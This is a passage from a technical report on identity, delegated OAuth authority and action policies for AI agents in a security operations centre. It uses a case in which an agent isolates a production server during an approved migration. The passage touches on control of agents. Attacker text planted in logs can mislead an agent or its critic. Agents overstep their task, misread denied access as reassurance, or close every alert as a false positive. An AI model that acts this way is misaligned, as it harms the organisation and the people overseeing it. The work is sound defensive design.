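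The type of credential determines how much harm a leak can cause. Suppose a misconfigured program writes the agent's EDR credential to a log, and an intruder reads the log.

If the credential is an API key, the intruder can use it immediately from any computer. The key does not show who is calling, so the EDR would treat the intruder as the agent. According to NIST, API keys also tend to give broad access to a service, without limits on particular actions. With a key to the isolation command, an intruder could take servers offline or reconnect a computer that the SOC had just isolated. The key would work until someone noticed and replaced it.

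Like an API key, a bearer token works for anyone who presents it, but it can list permitted actions and carry an expiry time. A token that lasts a year is little safer than an API key. If a token lasts ten minutes and allows only the isolation of staff laptops, an intruder who steals one has at most ten minutes to use it and can use it only to isolate those laptops.

DPoP, short for Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, binds a token to a key. The agent creates a key pair, keeps the private key and obtains a token that works only with that key. With every request, the agent also sends a short signed proof containing the request type, the destination address and the time. The service checks that the signature comes from the key bound to the token. Since the private key never leaves the agent, the intruder who copied the token from the log cannot produce a new proof.

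| Credential | An intruder copies it from a log | An intruder controls the agent's computer |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Can use everything the key opens until someone replaces it | Can do the same |
| Bearer token | Can do what the token permits until it expires | Can do the same, and can probably obtain new tokens |
| DPoP-bound token | Cannot use the token without the private key | Can make the agent's computer sign requests, and may be able to copy the key |

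DPoP has a smaller weakness too. If the log also captured a recent proof, the intruder might be able to repeat that one request, unless the service rejects old or repeated proofs. Kasselman and colleagues warn of a similar risk with signed messages in general and recommend short lifetimes and a unique identifier for each message. They also suggest keeping private keys in special hardware, which makes them harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer could still use the keys without copying them.

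Specialists disagree about whether agents should use API keys. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. The Coalition for Secure AI tolerates them for simple, low-risk calls if they give very little access and the organisation replaces them often. The disagreement hardly affects the containment agent, which is high-risk by either standard. For an agent that only looks up addresses in a public list of malicious websites, a key limited to those lookups seems acceptable, because a thief would gain almost nothing from it.

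### Agent type, running copy or task

A busy SOC may run many copies of the same agent at once, each on a different alert. The SOC has to decide whether all the copies share one identity, each copy has its own, or each task gets a new one.

A single identity shared by all copies of an agent type is the easiest to administer, because the SOC maintains only one entry and one set of permissions. But if 20 copies are running and one isolates the wrong server, the EDR's log records only the agent type, and investigators need other records to find the copy responsible. An attacker who steals the shared credential can pose as any copy, and the SOC cannot revoke the credential without stopping all 20.

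If each running copy of an agent has its own identity, the SOC can see from the log which copy acted and cut it off while the others keep running. But this creates a large number of short-lived identities. John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, points out in Biometric Update's report that an agent may exist for only a few seconds and can multiply quickly. No administrator could register such copies by hand, so software has to create and remove their identities.

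Giving an agent a new identity for each task allows the most exact attribution, because every action can be traced to one alert. The agent's permissions can also end with the investigation. But a SOC with 100 alerts a day, the median in Kohgadai's survey, would create 36,500 identities a year. Unless each identity were linked to the agent type, it would be hard to tell how often a given version of the agent had been wrong.

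Specialists have not yet settled how an AI agent's identity should be defined and managed. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether the information attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. In its guidance, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends a short-lived identity for each running copy of an agent, but also a persistent identity for the agent's whole life. It tells organisations to begin by ending shared accounts, yet allows a "crew" of cooperating agents to share one service account.

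The first of these conflicts has a fairly simple solution. The registry can keep one permanent identifier for the agent type, each copy can receive its own short-lived credential that refers to that identifier, and every request can include the alert number. This gives the SOC most of the attribution that separate task identities would provide, without 36,500 registry entries.

A shared crew account is harder to justify in a SOC. If a crew like the three-agent investigator in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* could also isolate computers and shared an account, the EDR could not limit isolation to one agent or record which agent used it. The coalition asks organisations to keep the crew's keys in protected hardware and replace them regularly, which makes theft less likely but still does not identify which agent acted.

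### Renewal, change and retirement

Each time a credential is about to expire, the issuer can repeat the platform check and consult the registry to decide whether the agent should still have access. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends issuing the new credential first, revoking the old one after a short grace period, and logging the reason for the change and who authorised it.

Kasselman and colleagues see short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation, since a stolen credential soon stops working by itself. But even an hour-long credential may last too long in a SOC, because CrowdStrike estimates that the average intruder would reach other computers well before it expired. The SOC still needs a way to revoke credentials in an emergency. Frequent renewal also makes the agent dependent on the issuer. If an attack takes the issuer offline for longer than a credential lasts, the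 agent loses access to its tools during the incident.

Changes to the agent are easier to miss, because nothing expires. If an engineer gives an investigation agent access to the isolation command and forgets to update its registry entry, the registry still lists it as a low-risk agent that reads logs. Fiske's group calls this "identity drift": an agent's abilities change while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same.

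A new model can cause drift even if the tools stay the same, because it may respond differently to the same instructions, as the two models in *SOCpilot* did. Reorganising an agent around the same model can also change its accuracy. A change to the model, instructions, tools or design should therefore be registered as a new version, and the agent should be retested and its risk class reviewed. The agent can keep its identifier. The coalition recommends keeping the identity stable and recording each version so that investigators can link an action to the exact state of the agent that took it.

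A retired agent may leave accounts behind in the SIEM, the EDR, the staff directory and the ticketing system. Fiske's group lists two resulting risks: orphaned identities, which outlive their agents, and dormant credentials, which an attacker can exploit. A forgotten credential that can isolate computers would be valuable to an intruder, and with the agent no longer in use, nobody would be watching what the credential was used for.

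According to the Coalition for Secure AI, an organisation retires an agent by revoking its identity, cancelling its tokens, erasing its private keys, dealing with any sensitive data it stored and withdrawing any authority it had passed on to other agents. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard mentioned by Booth and colleagues, could help by automating the creation, updating and removal of identities across many systems. It works only for products that support it, so someone has to check the others by hand. The registry entry should stay, marked as retired, and no later agent should receive the same identifier. Otherwise, an investigator reading an old log could blame the wrong agent.

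### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is working on practical guidance for much of this through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The project began in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which proposed applying existing identity standards, including SPIFFE and SCIM, to agents inside enterprises. It listed office work, software development and security as possible uses to demonstrate.

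The paper describes security agents as agents that analyse security information and take or recommend action. It rates their risk as elevated because security data is sensitive. That reason is sound but incomplete, since an agent that can isolate servers can do serious damage without leaking any data.

Galluzzo, a member of the NIST team, counts more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the outline of a conference talk. At another event, he said that most respondents want to adapt existing standards, while a smaller group wants something new, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds a similar consensus among companies that answered a separate NIST request, which is that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines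 are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies, such as Okta, sell identity products and would benefit from an approach that extends them.

The Kantara Initiative's experience partly supports the smaller group. Fiske's team planned to extend its existing list of identity risks to cover agents, but concluded that agents needed a separate list. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an agent is a running program and existing standards identify running programs well. The standards deal less well with what is new about agents, such as which model was in use and what the agent was trying to do.

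In September, NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, apparently the ones its August post mentioned as a draft. It has also released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub where it will accept feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September.

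The most important document so far is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post of 27 October that sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have an identity distinct from those of the people and systems it works for, and the organisation should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes are high. The organisation should separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, and should record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

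NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for enterprises and, in a change from the February paper, for consumers. It will then publish a practice guide with example designs and lessons from the laboratory. Security is still only a possible demonstration subject, so a SOC that deploys agents today has to test these methods on its own tools.

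## Delegated authority: whose permissions an agent uses

In the migration case, a log entry with the containment agent's own identifier would show which program isolated the server, but not whose authority it used. An agent can use an analyst's permissions, under the analyst's name or its own, or permissions that the SOC gave it in advance. The choice determines what limits apply to the agent and whom an investigator can ask about the decision afterwards.

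### Three sources of authority

An agent impersonates an analyst when other systems cannot tell the two apart. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, points out that a company can still limit impersonation. For example, the company could issue a token in the analyst's name that lasts five minutes and permits one action. This reduces the damage the agent can do, but the log still attributes the action to the analyst.

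An agent that acts on an analyst's behalf keeps its own identity and uses some of the analyst's rights. Its token identifies the analyst as the subject, whose authority the agent uses, and the agent as the actor. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that this arrangement should replace impersonation, which leaves nobody clearly accountable.

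The third arrangement is common in a SOC. For example, an alert starts the agent at 3 a.m., and the agent isolates a server under standing authority, meaning permissions the SOC gave to the agent itself. In everyday language the SOC has delegated this power, but in the terms used by Jones and colleagues, an agent acting directly for itself is neither impersonating anyone nor using delegated rights.

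| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | What the EDR's log can show | What an investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The analyst's | The analyst isolated the server | Whether the analyst or an agent did it |
| Acting on an analyst's behalf | The part of the analyst's permissions that the token covers | The containment agent isolated the server for the analyst | What the analyst asked the agent to do |
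| Standing authority | The agent's own | The containment agent isolated the server | What started the agent, and who gave it this permission |

A product may record less than this. If the EDR stores only the subject of each token, an action the agent takes on the analyst's behalf will look like the analyst's own. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. A SOC can find out what its tools record by having the agent isolate a test computer and then reading the log.

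The same agent may also switch arrangements during an incident. If an analyst joins partway through and tells the agent to isolate a second server, that action should use the analyst's authority, even though the investigation began under the agent's own.

### When nobody is there to consent

OAuth 2.0, the family of standards behind most of these tokens, usually relies on a person's consent. In the user-approval flow that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the agent sends the user to an authorisation server, where the user signs in and approves the requested access. The server then issues the agent a token.

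An agent started by an alert has no such user. It could request permission from the person whose account it would disable, but if an intruder controls that account, the request could go to the intruder. The authority to disable the account belongs to the company, which exercises it through the SOC.

OAuth also has a flow for programs that act for themselves, called the client credentials grant. The agent proves its own identity and receives a token without any user. Because nobody approves the particular task, the SOC has to set permissions in advance that cover every alert the agent might receive. South considers such advance approval at odds with least privilege. He finds that OAuth works well when an agent operates within one organisation's systems while its user waits, but may fall short for highly autonomous agents.

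The draft standard *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) allows a program that reacts to a condition to request a token for itself or for a user it selects from information it has. A SOC's agent could therefore fill the empty subject field by looking up the duty roster and entering the analyst on shift. The log would then connect an outage to someone who had made no decision about it.

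*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes one field for the acting agent and another for the person or system that started it. Autonomous agents can omit the second field, which is more accurate than naming someone who didn't start the agent. Without that field, an investigator could start from the alert number and the agent's registered owner.

### How a token exchange works

Suppose instead that the analyst on duty opens the ransomware alert and assigns it to the containment agent. The agent needs a token that combines the analyst's authority with its own identity. It can get one through a token exchange:

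1. The agent receives a token that represents the analyst. This token can include a `may_act` field, which identifies the agent as a party allowed to act for the analyst.
2. The agent contacts the authorisation server and proves its identity with its own credential. If the server skipped this check, anyone who stole the analyst's token could trade it for others.
3. The agent sends the analyst's token as the `subject_token` and a token for itself as the `actor_token`. It also specifies the audience, which is the system where it will use the new token, and the scope, which is the permission it wants.
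4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this analyst. It can grant a narrower scope than the agent requested, but it then has to state what it granted.
5. The server returns the new token, usually with its lifetime.
6. The agent presents the new token to the EDR, which checks that the token is genuine and current, that the EDR is the intended audience, and that the scope covers isolation.

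For the migration case, the contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "duty-analyst@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/soc/containment-agent"
  },
  "aud": "https://edr.company.example",
  "scope": "computers:isolate",
  "exp": 1789441800
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the issuer. The subject (`sub`) is the analyst, the actor (`act`) is the agent and the audience (`aud`) is the EDR. The expiry time (`exp`), given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 3:10 a.m. UTC on 15 September 2026. If the server issued the token at 3:05, the agent has five minutes to use it. The agent cannot use the token to freeze the service account if another system manages that account. But it can isolate any computer the EDR controls, because the scope does not specify a target.

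A SOC should check how its authorisation server handles the `actor_token`. Without one, the exchange can only produce an impersonation token. If one is supplied, the server's policy still determines whether the new token identifies both parties.

The exchange also doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If the company revokes the analyst's token at 3:06, the agent's token keeps working until 3:10 unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking a delegation cancel every later delegation that depends on it, and that delegated tokens last only seconds to minutes.

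### From coordinating agent to containment tool

SOCs can also divide the work between agents. Suppose the analyst assigns the alert to a coordinating agent, which passes it to an investigating agent, which calls the EDR's isolation command. The investigating agent should exchange the token it received for one that is valid only for the EDR, rather than forward the original. Kasselman and colleagues warn against tools forwarding the tokens they receive, because this makes theft more likely and helps an attacker reach other systems.

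The authority should shrink along the way. The permissions and lifetimes in this example are invented:

| Agent using the token | System that accepts it | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Investigating agent | Searching logs and isolating computers linked to the alert | 30 minutes |
| Investigating agent | SIEM | Searching logs about the application server | 10 minutes |
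| Investigating agent | EDR | Isolating the application server | 2 minutes |

Under the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance, the scope of delegated authority should narrow at each hop and must never exceed the delegating party's permissions. The investigating agent can therefore isolate the server only if the coordinating agent's token already covered isolation. A SOC that wants its investigating agent to be read-only cannot route containment through that agent. The investigating agent would have to report its findings to the coordinating agent, which would then call the EDR itself.

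Token exchange does not guarantee this narrowing. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting scope to reduce abuse, but leave the contents of each token largely to local policy. South lists the lack of clear ways to reduce scope in delegation chains as an unsolved problem. The SOC therefore has to configure its authorisation server to refuse any request for more authority than the incoming token carries.

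The final token can preserve the history of the chain by placing one actor inside another:

```json
"sub": "duty-analyst@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/soc/investigating-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/soc/coordinating-agent"
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. The full list is useful to an investigator, but according to Jones and colleagues, the EDR must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides on access. They describe earlier actors as "informational only".

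Under this rule, if the SOC discovers a fault in the coordinating agent, the EDR is not allowed to refuse an isolation request just because the token lists that agent as an earlier actor. The authorisation server therefore has to apply any restriction on that agent earlier, when the investigating agent submits a token that still lists the coordinating agent as the current actor.

The rule also conflicts with part of the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance. In the coalition's example of an agent that processes invoices, gateways and other services enforce a maximum number of delegations at every hop. A service that enforced this limit by counting nested actors would violate the standard. The coalition's other suggestions, such as short lifetimes and restrictions on further exchanges, avoid the problem.

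### Naming the target and the transaction

The scope in the example token permits isolation without saying which computer. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field for more precise permissions, called `authorization_details`. An agent could use it to request permission to isolate one server:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "edr_containment",
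    "actions": ["isolate"],
    "identifier": "application-server-12"
  }
]
```

An EDR that supports this field can reject an attempt to isolate any other computer. It would still have accepted the command in the migration case, because the agent isolated the server it intended to.

Transaction Tokens are designed to keep details from being lost or altered as a request passes through several services. A central service signs a token that contains a transaction number, the subject, the purpose, the program that requested the token and any details that must stay the same. For a containment action, those details could include the alert number and the target server. Each service checks the signature and passes the same token on. If a compromised service changed the server's name, the next service would detect the change. The tokens last minutes at most. An agent started by an alert can request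 a token by presenting a statement it has signed itself.

A token that every service passes on unchanged carries the same permissions at every hop. The central service can replace it with a narrower one, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that replacements may defeat the main purpose of the tokens. The transaction's details also have to be known when it begins, which suits an isolation command but not an investigation. A SOC could therefore begin a new transaction when the agent is ready to isolate something.

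Transaction Tokens are valid only within one trust domain. A cloud EDR run by another company is probably outside that domain, so the agent would need a separate access token for it. Another draft describes how to carry identity and authority between domains. The IETF's steering group had approved that draft by June, according to an implementation report published through the IETF (2026).

The standards and drafts have reached different stages:

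| Document | Authors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Jones and colleagues | Proposed Standard, January 2020 |
| OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests | Lodderstedt and colleagues | Proposed Standard, May 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working group draft, version 11 of July 2026; the group has reached consensus and plans to submit it for approval in December |
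| Transaction Tokens For Agents | Raut | Individual draft of May 2026, with a stated expiry of 23 November |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | McGuinness | Individual draft of April 2026, with a stated expiry of 29 October |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Kasselman and colleagues | A working group adopted it after the July 2026 version and continues it under a new name |

The IETF gives a specification the formal status of "Proposed Standard" after reviewing and approving it. An individual draft has no such backing, so a SOC that builds on one should expect the fields to change.

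### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that acts for a requester who lacks them. Suppose a help-desk employee may send messages to the SOC's agent but may not isolate computers. The employee tells the agent that the application server looks infected and asks it to isolate the server. The agent uses its own standing authority, the EDR allows the action because the agent has permission, and the server goes offline. An intruder who had taken over the employee's account could do the same.

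The SOC can prevent this by making the agent use the requester's authority. The agent would have to exchange the employee's token for one that permits isolation, and the authorisation server would refuse because the employee has no isolation right to delegate. The EDR can also check both the agent (the actor) and the person it acts for (the subject). In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, a payment service accepts a request only if the actor is the invoice agent, the subject is an accounts payable analyst, and the request meets limits on amount, supplier and risk. An equivalent EDR rule could require the actor to be the containment agent and the subject to be an analyst with isolation rights.

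This protection fails if the agent can fall back on its standing authority after the server refuses. Software outside the model should therefore choose the credential based on who or what made the request. The choice is harder in a shared incident channel, where a trainee and a senior analyst may both give the agent instructions. South notes that no popular protocol supports agents that work for several people with different permissions. Using the requester's permissions is safer than using those of the most senior person in the channel.

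Delegation can stop an employee from borrowing an agent's permissions, but it doesn't prevent the similar confusion that planted text causes. An attacker who writes an instruction into a log presents no token, so the authorisation server has no requester to check. The agent reads the instruction while holding its own permissions if an alert started it, or some of the analyst's permissions if a senior analyst did. In either case, delegation only limits the permissions the agent can misuse.

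### Least privilege when the path is unknown

Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its current task needs. The SOC can list these permissions in advance for an isolation command, but not for an investigation, because each finding determines the next search. NIST warns that agents may try several unpredictable paths to a goal and, if they have broad access, use unexpected tools or data.

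Permissions that are too narrow can also cause harm. In the migration case, the seemingly sensible restriction of an agent to the alert, the SIEM and the EDR would have prevented it from checking a change calendar for the approved migration. If a tool returns an empty list for records that the agent is not allowed to read, the agent could take this as reassurance, as agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* usually did, and dismiss a real attack. The tool should instead report that access was denied.

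A SOC can use separate identities for reading and acting. The reading identity can search widely but change nothing, while the acting identity can carry out only a few containment actions. An intruder who steals the reading credential cannot use it to take a server offline. The Coalition for Secure AI's invoice agent similarly has separate credentials for reading invoices, reading purchase orders and making limited payments. But the agent holds all three, so an intruder who controlled it could probably use them all. The separation is stronger if each identity is held by a different program, running on its own machine.

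Even then, separate identities would not necessarily have prevented the outage. If the investigating agent mistakes a migration for ransomware and the containment agent acts on that finding, the server still goes offline. Planted text could have the same effect. The coalition's list of threats includes this case, in which two agents together perform an action neither could perform alone. Separate identities help here only if the containment agent checks something for itself, such as the change calendar, before it acts.

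The alternative is to issue permissions for each task. This works well for containment, because the agent has identified the server before it asks to isolate it. The authorisation server can then issue a token for that server that expires within minutes. For reading, the SOC must either grant broad access at the start or have the agent ask repeatedly. At 100 alerts a day and 25 searches per alert, asking before every search would produce 2,500 requests a day, too many for people to review carefully. South expects such volumes to lead to reflexive approval. If software reviews the requests, it may have to rely on reasons that the agent wrote after reading an attacker's text.

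An individual IETF draft would let an agent's permissions grow during a task. When the agent attempts an operation that needs confirmation, the tool returns a challenge. The agent takes it to an authorisation server, which obtains any required approval and issues a token for that operation. The SOC would not have to predict every permission an investigation might need, but an intruder could spread while the agent waited for a person to approve an operation.

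The two approaches work best together. A SOC can give the investigating agent fairly broad, read-only access to the sources it is likely to need, including business records such as the change calendar, and require a new permission for each containment target. This is design reasoning, since none of these standards and guides reports a trial in a SOC. NIST warns that even tight limits can fail if the agent exploits a vulnerability or uses a stray credential to gain more access.

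### Valid permission and the assigned purpose

Several readers who commented on NIST's post object that even narrow permissions cannot show that an action serves the task. One points out that an agent may switch tools, delegate work or find another path to its goal. The organisation could then lose track of whether the agent was doing what somebody had asked, even if it knew every identity and every authorisation was valid. Another comments that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. The objection is sound, although some of the commenters promote their own products or papers.

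The Coalition for Secure AI offers a partial solution to overreach, in which a token can include an intent field that describes the agent's purpose. A policy can use this field to allow reading while blocking changes. If the SOC has assigned only an investigation, the EDR could then reject an isolation command even from an agent that is normally allowed to isolate computers. This works only if the agent cannot write the field itself, because an agent that had drifted from its task could otherwise declare a different purpose.

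An intent field would not have helped in the migration case. The analyst's assignment, the agent's stated purpose and the isolation command would all have concerned ransomware on the same server, so every field in the token could have been correct. The mistake was believing that the server had ransomware, which a token cannot confirm or refute. To catch it, software outside the agent would have needed to check for an approved change before the EDR isolated the server.

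## Deciding which actions an agent may take without approval

An agent with a valid token can still contain a system by mistake, so a SOC needs an action policy that states which actions an agent may take without approval, on which assets and under which conditions. It also needs software that applies the policy before a command runs.

### How a policy check works

If a SOC writes a rule such as "do not isolate production servers" into the agent's instructions, the model may misread it, or an attacker's planted text may override it. AWS calls prompt instructions alone insufficient and advises an external, deterministic check before the tool runs, meaning one that gives the same answer whenever the request and the facts are the same.

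Two programs usually share this work. A policy service, which the standards call a policy decision point, compares the proposed action with the rules. An enforcement point sits between the agent and the tool and holds the command until it has an answer. In the migration case, the check could run like this:

1. The agent proposes to isolate the application server.
2. The enforcement point looks up the server in the company's inventory and change calendar. It finds a production server that customers depend on, with an approved migration in progress.
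3. The policy service compares the asset, the time, the sensitivity of the data and the type of response with the rules.
4. The policy service allows the action, refuses it or escalates it to a person.
5. The enforcement point sends the command to the EDR or withholds it.

The agent must not be able to bypass the enforcement point. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the EDR credential to the enforcement point, not the agent.

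Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for the question and the answer. The standard comes from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group and became final in January. Each request names a subject, an action and a resource, and can add context:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "spiffe://company.example/soc/containment-agent"
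  },
  "action": { "name": "isolate" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "server",
    "id": "application-server-12",
    "properties": {
      "environment": "production",
      "customer_facing": true,
      "data_sensitivity": "internal"
    }
  },
  "context": {
    "time": "2026-09-15T03:05:10Z",
    "approved_change": "bulk file migration"
  }
}
```

The policy service could answer:

```json
{
  "decision": false,
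  "context": { "reason": "approved change in progress" }
}
```

AuthZEN lets a SOC replace its policy service without rebuilding every enforcement point. The SOC sets the rules, so a product that supports the standard may still have a policy that allows this isolation.

The check also depends on who supplies the facts. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) describes how to build the request from a tool call. The Model Context Protocol is a common way for agents to find and use tools. A gateway or the tool's server fills in some fields from the access token and others from values the agent supplied with the call. In one example, the agent supplies the number of the case it is working on. This is harmless, but a mistaken or manipulated agent could describe a production server as a test machine. The enforcement point should therefore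 take the asset class and change status from the company's own records.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote in May 2026 with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can exploit a stale "allow" decision. It recommends a central policy check for every request. With that check, a permission granted at 2 a.m. could not be reused for a request made after a migration began at 3 a.m.

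AuthZEN's basic answer is either true or false, with no value for "ask a person". *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to add one. The policy service refuses the action but marks the refusal as one that an approval could lift. The enforcement point then sends a request to an approval service and receives a reference number for checking progress. If an analyst approves, the enforcement point queries the policy service again, and the action runs only if the new answer is "allow". The second check matters because someone may have added a migration to the change calendar while the analyst was deciding.

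McGuinness's proposal deals with missing authority and leaves missing information to other mechanisms. For example, if the enforcement point has not checked the change calendar, it should do so before involving an analyst. Both proposals are at an early stage. A working group of the OpenID Foundation (2026) approved them as official drafts in June and plans further review and testing.

### SecODD's operating domain

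SecODD, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, is a framework for writing the rules. It is based on the operational design domain used for self-driving cars, which might cover motorways in dry weather and exclude everything else. SecODD defines a security agent's domain by asset classes (*A*), time windows (*T*), data sensitivity (*D*) and permitted responses (*P*).

domain ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

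The right-hand side stands for every possible combination of the four, and the domain is the set of combinations in which the agent may act. A SOC could allow an agent to isolate test machines at any hour but staff laptops only while an analyst is on duty. Four separate lists of permitted values could not express that rule. The worked example by Kang and colleagues is simpler and does use separate lists:

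| Dimension | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production computers; sandboxed identities | Production identity roles; services that customers use |
| Time | Supervised normal operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migrations, deployments and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and other low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
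| Response | Observe, alert, slow activity down, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across the company; change policies that affect several customers |

People can use some values outside the domain. In the example, two people can approve an action on a production asset that the agent may not take alone.

SecODD also defines four control states, which describe how much the agent may do at a given moment. Three of them match the advisory, reversible and high-impact authority that a SOC can give an agent, and the fourth is a halt. Each working state has a tier of obligations:

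| Control state | What happens | Tier and main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The agent proposes and a person decides | Tier 1: ordinary AI governance |
| Reversible automated | The agent contains a threat if the SOC can undo the action within a set time | Tier 2: risk assessment, override, logging, rollback and safety updates |
| High-impact automated | The agent takes actions that the organisation authorised beforehand, and people review them afterwards | Tier 3: also formal authorisation, independent validation, financial responsibility and reporting to a registry |
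| Halt | The SOC suspends the agent and reduces its authority to a minimum | None |

An agent's tier belongs to its deployment, so it doesn't change when the agent's state changes during an incident. A tier 2 agent that drops to the advisory state during a migration, for example, still has all the obligations of tier 2. SecODD also includes a measure of whether a person could still intervene in time and a model for allocating responsibility afterwards.

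Tier 3, the top tier, allows less autonomy than its name suggests. Kang and colleagues require two people to approve tier 3 actions that affect identities, customer-facing assets or policies shared between customers. Most of their examples of high-impact actions fall into these categories.

### The migration case under these rules

In the migration case, Kang and colleagues place the agent in the reversible state and assume that the evidence, the human override and the rollback all meet their requirements. The isolation still fails their review because they count it as outside the company's declared domain, which did not include the migration window. They blame the company in part, because it had not connected the agent's rules to its change records.

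This verdict would help an auditor, but it would not have stopped the agent. If the rules don't mention migrations, a policy service allows the command at that time. Kang and colleagues propose a stronger remedy. Whenever information about changes is missing or out of date, the agent falls back to the advisory state and asks an analyst. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and suspend the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical asset.

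Under the worked example, the server would also fail on its asset class because customers use it. But SecODD allows exceptions, so a severe ransomware indicator and a recent attestation can together temporarily permit isolating a production asset. In the migration case, the severe indicator was the agent's mistake. An attestation might confirm that approved software was running, but it would not show that the renaming was an attack. The two independent signs therefore matter most for this exception, and at least one should not depend on the agent's reading of the alert.

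For their evaluation, Kang and colleagues reasoned through this case and one other invented incident. They describe the results as illustrative and measured nothing in a working SOC. Their paper shows how a SOC could write an action policy, but not how many outages the policy would prevent or how many justified containments it would delay.

### An autonomy matrix and other tiers

A SOC can also record its decisions in an autonomy matrix, a table with one row for each workflow. Each row sets a separate level of independence for different kinds of action, names the person who answers for the decision and gives the date on which the permission lapses. Two rows might look like this:

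| Workflow | Reading | Reversible changes | Permanent changes | Accountable person | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts on staff workstations | Alone | Alone, up to ten isolations an hour | After approval | SOC manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Alerts on production servers | Alone | After approval | Person only | Head of infrastructure | 31 December 2026 |

A manager can read this matrix in a minute, and because the agent's authority expires, someone has to review its record before renewing that authority. SecODD is better at describing conditions that change by the hour, such as a migration window. The two work well together if the matrix records what managers have decided and the policy service applies the detailed SecODD domain. Someone then has to compare the matrix with the live rules regularly, because an engineer could change the rules without updating the matrix.

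Separating reversible changes from permanent ones takes care. A SOC can reconnect an isolated computer, but stopping a suspicious program destroys whatever it held in memory, which may be the only evidence of the attack. Reversible changes also differ in impact, so the example puts isolating a laptop and isolating the application server in separate rows, even though both use the same command.

Recent designs for SOC agents set similar limits on autonomous action but rely on different safeguards. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), agents can search for information without approval, but an analyst has to approve the most serious commands. Reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, runs automatically after a "critic" agent has checked the reasoning. *AgentSOC* checks each proposed playbook against limits on business impact, then begins with a dry run. A critic agent may catch poor reasoning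 that fixed rules would miss, but text that misled the first agent could also mislead the critic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using a second agent of this kind alongside limits that agents cannot override.

They also advise that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) comes close to breaking this rule because the main agent in its design, which has not been validated in production, routes actions to human review. That is acceptable if fixed rules determine the route, but the paper lists low confidence as one reason for review, and an overconfident agent would send too few actions to a person.

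Tiers also miss harm an agent causes by failing to act. *The future of governing AI agents*, an article by the security software vendor Elastic, gives the example of a triage agent that labels every alert a false positive. Such an agent never leaves its approved tier. An action policy should therefore treat closing an alert as an action with its own conditions, such as positive evidence that the activity was harmless.

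### When acting costs less than waiting

Tiers are a rough guide to which actions are worth the risk. Comparing the damage from a mistaken action with the damage from waiting gives a more precise one. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that an attack is real, *F* the damage from a false containment, and *D* the extra damage a real attack does while the SOC waits for a person.

If the agent acts without waiting for approval, it causes unnecessary disruption when there is no attack, but waiting lets a real attack do more damage to the company.

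expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of waiting = *p* × *D*

Acting costs less on average when (1 − *p*) × *F* is smaller than *p* × *D*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

act at once if *p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

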